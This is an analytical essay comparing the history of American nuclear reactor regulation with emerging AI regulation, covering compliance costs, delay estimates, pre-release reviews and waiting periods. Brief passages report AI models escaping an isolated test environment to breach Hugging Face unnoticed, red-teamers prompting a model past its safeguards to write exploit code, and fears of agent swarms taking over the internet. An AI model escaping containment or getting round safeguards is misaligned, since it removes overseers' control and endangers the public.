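China has kept reactor costs low even though its government adopted new reactor types with more safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The first plants of each type cost more and took longer to build, but the government then ordered more of the same types, and costs have not kept climbing as they did in the United States.

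Comparing reactor costs in China with those elsewhere can't isolate the effect of regulation, because Chinese workers also earn less, the state lends at low interest rates, and utilities can count on growing demand. Nordhaus notes that the countries most often praised for standard designs also had state-owned utilities and central planning. A country with one builder, one regulator and one long-term plan is likely to have both stable rules and repeated designs, so comparing countries can't show how much each contributes.

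### Strict rules and changing rules

The US Navy is a useful test because its reactors must meet strict safety requirements, but it doesn't rely on the kind of divided industry that built American power stations. It has powered more than 200 ships with reactors and used one reactor model in 98 submarines. For the Virginia class of submarines, its builders fixed the requirements early and had half of the design ready when construction began, compared with a tenth for the previous class. The first boat cost about $2.8 billion, 50% over budget, but the cost per boat later fell below $2 billion after adjusting for inflation.

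Nuclear propulsion was expensive even with stable requirements. A naval study in 1961 estimated that a nuclear surface ship would cost about one and a half times as much as an oil-fired one. The Navy accepts the higher price because its nuclear ships can travel for years without refueling. Utilities have to compete with coal and gas, so reactors might have lost many orders in the 1970s even under ideal rules.

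Fixed rules also help less when the design is unfinished. Vogtle's owners received the newer combined license, which was supposed to prevent the kind of changes that had disrupted earlier projects. But parts of the AP1000 proved almost impossible to install as drawn, and the license made it harder to change them on site. Factory-made sections also arrived late, and few workers had built a reactor before. Pielke notes that the second of the two new units cost less than the first, so American builders can still learn when they repeat a design.

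The evidence shows that safety rules were a substantial cause of the American increase, but not what share of it they caused. The average cost of a plant rose from about $700 to about $3,100 per kilowatt in eight years, according to the Energy Information Administration. If rules caused 30% of that increase, plants would still have cost about $2,400 without them, and lighter regulation would not have saved the industry. If rules caused 70%, plants would have cost about $1,400 without them, and utilities might have started ordering again in the 1980s. No existing study is good enough to rule out either figure.

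The evidence is more consistent about when rules raise costs the most. Costs were steadier where builders repeated a design under stable requirements and rose fastest where requirements changed during construction. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could plan and budget much more easily for a demanding test that stays the same for years than for rules that keep changing.

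## Whether an accident can turn public fear into lasting rules

The most abrupt changes to American reactor rules came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when utilities held construction permits for about 95 unfinished plants. The accident is the obvious precedent for how strict AI regulation might begin, because frightened voters demanded action and officials wrote rules that outlasted the fear. It is much less certain that the accident also stopped utilities from ordering reactors.

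### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant's second unit stopped supplying water. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping, and they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

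The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But for several days the agency's chairman worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. Officials contradicted one another in public, and about 144,000 people left the area before the agency's staff worked out that the vessel contained too little oxygen for the bubble to burn.

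The NRC then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms, piping, fire protection and backup water supplies, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also temporarily stopped issuing operating licenses. According to the NRC's history, this freeze ended in February 1980 for fuel loading and low-power tests, and the first full-power license followed that August. The agency licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years.

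A new evacuation rule harmed some plants more than the freeze did. It required each utility to plan with state and local authorities how to evacuate everyone within ten miles, but the NRC could not force a state to take part. New York refused to help plan for Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island, and the utility eventually agreed never to operate it commercially. Massachusetts refused to plan for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, but in 1988 the NRC agreed to judge a plan that the utility had written itself. It licensed Seabrook in 1990, 17 years after the owners applied to build it.

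The evacuation rule required some planning and a few drills from most utilities. But it was ruinous for Shoreham because it gave a hostile governor something close to a veto over the finished plant. Lawmakers could unintentionally create the same kind of veto if they write an AI rule that depends on the cooperation of a state, an auditor or a rival agency.

### Cancellations before and after the accident

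Utilities finished 52 of the 94 reactors that Poberejsky and Gex count as under construction at the time of the accident, and abandoned the other 42. Some of the abandoned plants were nearly complete. According to POWER (2018), the owner of the Zimmer plant in Ohio converted it to coal after spending $1.6 billion and finishing 97% of the work, and a utility had spent $4 billion on the Midland plant in Michigan when it abandoned the nuclear project.

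People disagree about how much the accident is to blame for reactor cancellations. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Poberejsky and Gex answer that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, and only three before the accident. A Reuters list that DNA India published gives 28 and five, so the contrast holds with either count.

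Both sides can be right, because most of the early cancellations were of reactors that utilities had not started building, which cost little to drop. Abandoning a half-built plant meant writing off hundreds of millions of dollars, and utilities rarely did it before 1980.

New safety requirements could have produced that pattern by making half-built plants too expensive to finish, but so could a long slump. A utility short of money and customers cancels its unbuilt plants first and its half-built ones only if conditions worsen, which they did. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, note that a second oil shock came in the same year as the accident and that interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, while utilities still had far more capacity than they needed. A 1978 law had also opened the electricity market to independent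 producers, so investors rather than customers increasingly bore the risk of a project going over budget.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and caused delays for plants already under construction, but they doubt that utilities would have ordered more reactors without it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

### The estimate of 200 missing reactors

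Poberejsky and Gex tried to measure the accident's effect by building an imaginary United States in which it never happened. The technique, known as synthetic control, takes countries that did not experience an event and combines them in whatever proportions best match the affected country beforehand. If Y is the number of reactors in a country and w is the weight that the researchers give it, the estimated effect in year t is

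effect(t) = Y(US, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

where the sum runs over the other countries j. Choosing the weights to fit the years before 1979 gives these figures:

| Year | Actual US reactors | Weighted mix of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The two columns nearly agree in 1980 and then diverge. The claim that the accident left the country with about 200 fewer reactors comes from the gap of 188 in 2020.

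The method removes the effects of causes that hit every country in the mix alike, such as world oil prices, but it can't remove those peculiar to the United States. The gap therefore includes the effects of surplus power stations, utilities that couldn't raise money and the 1978 electricity law, as well as the accident. The good match in 1980 is also misleading, because the count includes plants still under construction. American orders had collapsed by 1975, but plants ordered earlier kept the total high for years.

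Poberejsky and Gex left Belgium, Spain and Sweden out of their comparison group because those countries had also tightened their rules and cut back construction, so including them would have hidden part of the effect. That is a fair reason, but the remaining group consists largely of countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. No other country has ever had as many as half of 284 reactors, so the weights must add up to far more than one. In effect, the researchers scaled up the building programs of countries with different fuel supplies and governments to American size.

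The result is also hard to reconcile with demand for electricity. Running as steadily as American plants do now, 284 one-gigawatt reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity. Utilities would have had to keep ordering reactors through years when they had too many power stations of every kind.

Poberejsky and Gex also argue that the accident led to a moratorium, noting that the NRC issued no construction permits from 1980 until 2012. But the NRC's history records that the agency received no applications after 1978, so for most of that time it had no applications to reject. The 200 reactors are best read as an upper limit on the accident's effect. The accident most clearly affected plants already under construction, and it probably made utilities slower to reconsider nuclear power once demand recovered.

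### How long the fear lasted

Before the Three Mile Island accident, Americans who wanted more reactors outnumbered those who didn't by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, found that the lead fell to one point just after the accident, recovered to 19 by August 1979, and was 12 the following January. Only 15% to 20% of people in any poll wanted to close every plant for good. The new rules remained in place for decades after the worst of the alarm had passed.

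Some of the hostility also came before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found that 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% favored one.

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, did not by itself turn the public against reactors. Lasting opposition to new ones grew later, and researchers are unsure why. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and turned firmly against new plants after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which draws on Rosa's own analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, mostly in parallel with the nuclear weapons buildup in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

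Organized interests helped turn fear into delay. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide through longer construction delays in democracies, and that the slowdown was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which discusses related work by Qian and two co-authors, says that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the disaster to lobby against new plants. Reactors had rich competitors that sold the same product and gained whenever a reactor was late. AI companies have many opponents, but no industry of that size sells a substitute for their products.

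### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within three days, Germany cancelled its plans to extend the lives of its reactors. Its moratorium became a permanent phase-out three months later, long before any investigators had reported. In Japan, about 170,000 people had to leave their homes. Within roughly a year, the country had suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity.

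Japan at first reacted more drastically than Germany, but its shutdown did not last. By February 2024 Japan had 12 reactors running again, while Germany had none. Poberejsky and Gex cite estimates that higher electricity prices from Japan's shutdown led to about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, and that air pollution from burning more fossil fuel caused thousands more.

Japan kept nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, while Germany, thousands of miles away, gave it up. The size of the accident clearly doesn't explain this difference. Germany had an old anti-nuclear movement, a party to represent it, and coal, whereas Japan imports nearly all its fuel. The forum post *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* makes a similar point about Chernobyl, after which public reactions across Europe were unrelated to how much radiation each country had received.

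Fear also does not always lead to rules. After Three Mile Island, only 13% of French people agreed that their country was immune from such an accident, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. France kept building reactors, which the forum post attributes partly to the protest movement having no political party behind it.

### Regulators who tried to loosen the rules

Public opposition can make safety rules hard to undo. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed exempting some radioactive material from regulation if it would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem a year, about the average dose from the Three Mile Island accident. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the agency shelved the idea.

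Later efforts went a little better. After consultants hired by the industry complained in 1994 that the agency was pricing nuclear power out of the market, the commissioners adopted a policy of using risk calculations to find requirements that were stricter than necessary. They didn't always trust the results, and in 1997 they required an extra water-spray system in a new Westinghouse design that, according to the calculations, was safe enough without it.

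A much bigger push came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and reconsider how it sets radiation limits. One stated reason was AI's need for electricity. TerraPower received a construction permit in March 2026, but it had applied in 2024, so the order doesn't fully explain the approval.

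The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected in its 2025 report *Fission for Algorithms* that the race to power data centers had become an excuse to weaken radiation standards and the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It objected on safety grounds and didn't dispute that rules can be loosened after they have been tightened.

Still, it took 46 years after Three Mile Island, and a new group of very rich customers, to get the rules broadly rewritten. Nobody has yet finished a plant under the new approach, so it is too early to say whether it will make reactors cheaper. A later president could also reverse it. The important difference for AI is timing. Utilities had little money or political support left by the time the rules tightened in 1979, whereas AI companies already have the wealth, customers and argument about foreign rivals that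 eventually helped loosen nuclear regulation.

### The AI incident of July 2026

AI had its own accident in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a break-in. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own unreleased models had been responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how they got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI's staff had not told them to do this and did not notice for several days.

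Researchers had long talked about a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm people without being a catastrophe, and many of them thought the Hugging Face break-in was one. But the first political fight was over open-weight models, even though the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company that had kept them private. Within days, dozens of technology companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo writes that these models were only three to six months behind private ones, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. The accident threatened open-weight developers who had not caused it, as Fukushima threatened reactor operators in Germany.

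The incident probably helped the proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had made by December, though none is law yet. The incident is harder to connect with the AI companies' calls for pacing. Amodei argued mainly that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to postpone its next training run.

When the Three Mile Island accident frightened the public in 1979, the NRC could act without waiting for Congress. It already had the power to stop issuing licenses, add requirements and apply them to half-built plants. According to the forum post on Three Mile Island, the legislative response was weak, and the body that utilities set up to police themselves did more good. No American agency can withhold a license from a frontier model, so fear of AI can't delay anything until Congress or a state legislature acts, and most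 fears fade before then. If Congress did create a licensing agency, however, the next accident could lead to new requirements within months.

### What polls on AI show

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. That looks like stronger opposition than nuclear power faced in 1979, but the poll questions were different.

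The closest nuclear equivalent is a poll question about a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered. After Three Mile Island, between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of one. Over the same months, the Harris poll usually found more people in favor of building reactors than against. People can want a technology to slow down and still want more of it, so the 64% figure is weak evidence that voters would support rules strict enough to stall AI. Opposition to new reactors also shifted by as much as 40 points depending on how strongly the question's wording assured respondents that the reactors would be safe.

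Agreement between the parties could help a bill pass, but it also means neither party has made slowing AI its own cause, as Germany's Greens did with opposition to nuclear power. Many Americans also use AI every day, while few people in 1979 had a personal reason to like reactors.

Opponents of nuclear power were strongest when they could fight a particular plant. People living near a reactor could demand a hearing, sue, or persuade a governor not to plan an evacuation. Some people living near data centers have also begun to organize, but a model has no neighbors to oppose it, and current law provides for no hearing before a company trains one.

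## Whether compliance can cost AI developers enough to slow them

Testing, reporting and oversight requirements could in principle make frontier AI too expensive to develop, even if no government banned it. Complying with the frontier AI laws in force in late 2026 costs far too little to do that, but the laws could become stricter. How much stricter laws would slow developers depends partly on the developers' own costs and budgets, which are changing very fast.

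### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act (*California SB 53 September 2025*, State of California, 2025) puts heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident. They must review the framework every year, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and normally report to the state every three months on the risks of using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

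Much of this was already routine. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted such frameworks, and a company can meet the release requirement with the system card it already publishes, which describes a model's tests and limits. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the final law left out the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals would have required.

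The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns about every eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company can also incur the penalty by breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Complying costs large companies so little that opponents may have worried more about later regulation. From January 2027, the act requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered. The changes could loosen the law as easily as tighten it, since the state might raise the compute threshold to keep it from covering more companies as training runs grow.

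New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Several bills in Congress would add reporting duties, but Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies don't currently have to disclose most information about how far they have automated their own research.

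The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

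### What compliance costs a large developer

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 of work to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of its cost in total. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had a reason to keep the figure low. The estimate also covers products such as software that screens job applicants, and it predates the rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament and the member states added. It is a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier developers, whose other costs are thousands of times larger without a matching increase in paperwork.

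Anthropic's accounts allow a rougher but more relevant comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's November stock market filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company of this size hired 1,000 people for compliance at $1 million a year each and spent another $1 billion a year on computing for required tests. These numbers are invented, and deliberately high for the laws described above. The total would be $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter, which is about 3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The largest possible European fine would be about the same amount.

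Anthropic recently lost a similar amount, about $600 million of revenue, to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by 47%. It also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

An extra $500 million a quarter for compliance would still hurt Anthropic. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made a profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15% of revenue, and compliance would take a fifth of that profit. But Anthropic spends far more on compute. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Even if Anthropic paid for compliance entirely by buying less compute, it would have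 to cut that spending by only about 5%.

Anthropic's spending commitments make it more vulnerable than its current costs do. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Like a utility with a half-built reactor, it has taken on obligations that make sense only if its income grows. A 3% compliance cost would barely affect its ability to pay, but a rule that kept its models out of large markets could reduce it substantially. Investors don't seem worried yet. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

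### Safety staff and reactor builders' indirect costs

Most of the cost increase in the standard Westinghouse plant came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The nearest equivalents at an AI company are safety staff and testing. Reactor builders needed more inspectors and engineers whenever crews installed more pipe, wire or concrete. But the AI laws attach most duties to a model, an incident or a calendar quarter, so a company that doubles its chips or its customers doesn't have to write twice as many reports.

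Staff also make up a smaller share of costs in AI development than in reactor construction. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. The cost of a safety specialist at $1 million a year equals about a fourteenth of Anthropic's revenue per employee. On a reactor site, such professionals accounted for more than half of labor costs.

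An AI company could face a problem like the reactor builders' if rules reached into its daily research. Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. If a law required an engineer to approve every change that an AI system made to training software, the systems would spend much of their time waiting, like the crews at Diablo Canyon. The company would have to pay the engineers, but it might lose more by giving up much of the speed it gains from using AI in research. California's law requires only that a company describe how it manages the risks of internal use.

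### How long a higher cost delays a capability

How long a rule delays a capability depends on how quickly AI is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well at 0.04 cents a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper so quickly.

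Suppose that a capability costs C today and that its cost falls by a factor g each year, so that after t years it costs C × g^(−t). A customer with a budget of B can afford it when

C × g^(−t) = B

If a rule multiplies the cost by m, the customer has to wait until

m × C × g^(−t) = B

Solving both equations for t and subtracting gives the extra wait:

delay = ln m / ln g years

With g = 13, a rule that doubles the cost delays the capability by about three months. An elevenfold increase, as large as the rise from the cheapest reactors of the 1960s to the most expensive later ones, delays it by about 11 months.

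The fall is not equally fast throughout. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a new score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Using all three rates gives these delays:

| Rule multiplies cost by | Newly reached score (75-fold a year) | Average (13-fold) | Two years later (4.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 days | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
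| 11 | 7 months | 11 months | 19 months |

For a technology whose cost isn't falling, g is 1 and ln g is zero, so no amount of waiting makes up for a higher cost. The cost of American reactors was flat or rising, so a utility that could not afford one in 1980 had no reason to expect a cheaper one in 1985.

Other estimates of g vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. A rule that doubles cost causes a delay equal to the time cost takes to halve, which is seven months at the slower rate. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* puts the halving time at between one and 2.4 months on one coding test. The length of the delay varies by method, but none of these estimates suggests that doubling the cost of using AI would cause a delay of several years.

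Prices could also be falling for reasons that won't last. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition pushes the price down. A reader of their article added that investors have been covering the losses of AI companies, so this subsidy may explain some of the fall. If the subsidy ended, costs would fall more slowly and the same rule would cause a longer delay.

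Another reader pointed out that real work costs more than the model's answers, because someone has to check them and sign off. The formula doesn't work for a rule that adds a fixed cost per answer. If the law requires a doctor to spend $5 worth of time on each answer, the total can't fall below $5, even when the answer costs a fraction of a cent. Such rules could keep AI expensive in medicine or law indefinitely.

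### What a developer at the frontier can afford

*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models has kept rising, so the 13-fold fall doesn't apply to them. A frontier developer spends a growing budget, mostly on compute, to reach the next capability rather than waiting for it to become cheap. A rule therefore delays the developer by taking away part of that budget.

Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. For a budget that grows by a factor G each year, instead of doubling, permanently losing a share s to compliance causes this delay:

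delay = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G years

The next table uses Anthropic's current growth, the 2.6-fold growth in AI computing capacity that Epoch AI measured over a year, and a 1.5-fold rate to represent a much slower market:

| Share of compute budget lost | Budget grows 4-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 20% | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |
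| 50% | 6 months | 9 months | 21 months |

The 5% row is the invented $2 billion program. It would cost Anthropic about two weeks.

The calculation treats spending on compute as a measure of progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, but better algorithms matter too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of the rules, the delays in the first column would shrink by almost half. They would probably shrink by less, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

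Losing half its budget to compliance would set a developer back six months if its spending quadruples every year, but nearly two years if its spending grows by only 50% a year. The same law would therefore cause a much longer delay when spending grows slowly.

### Burdens that keep growing

These are all one-off delays. To reduce the speed of progress itself, the burden has to keep growing, as it did for reactors.

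An elevenfold rise over 15 to 20 years is an increase of 13% to 17% a year. If rules raised the cost of a fixed AI capability by 17% a year while the underlying cost fell 13-fold a year, the capability would still become 11 times cheaper each year. On the delay formula's logarithmic scale, that is 94% of the old speed. A capability that would have become affordable to customers in three years would take about two months longer. To halve the speed, the rules would have to multiply the cost by 3.6 every year. At that rate, a requirement that cost $1 million in its first year would cost about $600 million in its sixth.

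Rising compliance costs would slow frontier developers more if their budgets were growing slowly. If rules made each unit of useful compute 17% more expensive every year, a company whose budget grows fourfold a year would advance at about 89% of its old speed, but one whose budget grows 1.5-fold would advance at only about 61%. Costs that rose every year, as they did in nuclear construction, could therefore seriously harm an AI industry whose spending growth had slowed to that of an ordinary boom, even though they would have little effect on today's industry.

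When AI laws were first under discussion, Amodei worried that legislation written before the risks were clear could create pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. He supported transparency laws partly for that reason. He now wants binding tests for the most powerful models, which would cost more than publishing a framework. Waiting for test results could also delay a release, and the cost of that delay doesn't appear in the compliance budget.

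### Smaller developers

A fixed cost takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and about 0.03% for Anthropic. California's revenue threshold spares smaller companies most of the work, though any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. The legislature also noted that smaller companies' models might become dangerous, and that it might then need to pass more legislation.

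If lawmakers extended the heavier duties, the most likely result would be fewer developers. The largest companies would face less competition and might feel less pressure to release models quickly. Nuclear regulation was harder on the utilities least able to bear it, but it also raised costs for the biggest. In AI, the companies most likely to build the next frontier model can pay for compliance most easily.

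### Liability

Legal claims could cost a developer far more than reports and tests. The duties in California's SB 53 add to those in other laws, so a company that pays the act's $1 million penalty can still be sued over the harm itself. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), an article on what AI companies must tell investors when they sell shares, cites the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement over training data as the sort of liability that belongs in a prospectus. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, which is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, but at its third-quarter rate the company earns that much in about eight days.

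Developers could also have to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a model helped to cause $100 billion of damage and a court held its developer responsible for all of it, the judgment would take more than two-thirds of the cash and credit that Anthropic reported in November. A company that put the chance of this at 1% a year would face an expected cost of $1 billion a year, half the cost of the hypothetical compliance program. A smaller developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so the threat might influence it less than the size of the damage suggests.

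In 1957 Congress protected reactor owners with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry could owe after an accident, because private insurers would not cover a large one. AI developers have no such cap. Whether courts would make them pay is uncertain, since a victim would have to show that the developer, and not only the person who misused the model, was legally responsible. If courts did, developers' potential liability would rise as their models became more capable, and a developer might keep its most capable system off the market even if no regulator required it to.

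## Whether reviews, waiting periods and computing limits can delay new models

A rule that costs a developer almost nothing to follow can still delay a model if the developer has to wait for permission. The length of the delay depends on what the company has to stop doing while it waits. A review before release stops sales, a waiting period on internal use keeps researchers from using the newest model, and a limit on compute reduces the research they can do. By December 2026 the American government had tried only reviews before release, apart from nineteen days in June when it forced two finished models off the market.

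### Review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory license or permit, and nothing in the order limits training or a company's use of its own models.

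An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may still wait longer than 30 days, because companies usually release a model widely only after the trusted partners have had it.

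A review before release does little to slow development, because the company's researchers can use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one while officials test it. The review also widens the gap between the models a company has and those outsiders know about.

A waiting period can slow the frontier only by delaying income. If a developer earned all its money from its newest model and every model came out 30 days late, its income and compute budget would follow their old paths 30 days behind. That is a one-off delay of a month at most, and a real developer would lose less because it goes on selling its older models.

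### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the department relied on export controls, a much stronger power than the order, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models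 for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

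Officials objected to a finished product under a standard that nobody had published beforehand, as happened to reactor builders. But Anthropic satisfied the officials in under three weeks by adding software, whereas a utility that had to strengthen installed pipe supports needed far longer.

The June directive affected sales much as withholding a license would. It also covered foreign staff, so it could affect work inside the company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as GovConWire reports, although the executive order had disclaimed any power to require approval. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has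 good reason to take part in the voluntary reviews.

### A wait before a model can help build its successor

Amodei argues for going further partly because of what AI companies could do with more time. In his September essay, he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but that current models can teach them a great deal. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

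Amodei notes in his November proposal that AI companies have used AI in their research for years, for dull jobs such as filtering data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor with no human involved. He wants to use a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to draw a line somewhere between the two, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, compared with 60. During the 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investors' pressure on AI companies to release models. According to the same report, Anthropic used its six-week postponement of pretraining to move staff to security and monitoring, and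 found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will extend the postponement if it isn't satisfied by January.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how long each kind of wait would delay two milestones, if companies applied it to every improvement in their models:

| Wait before a model can assist research | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
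|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
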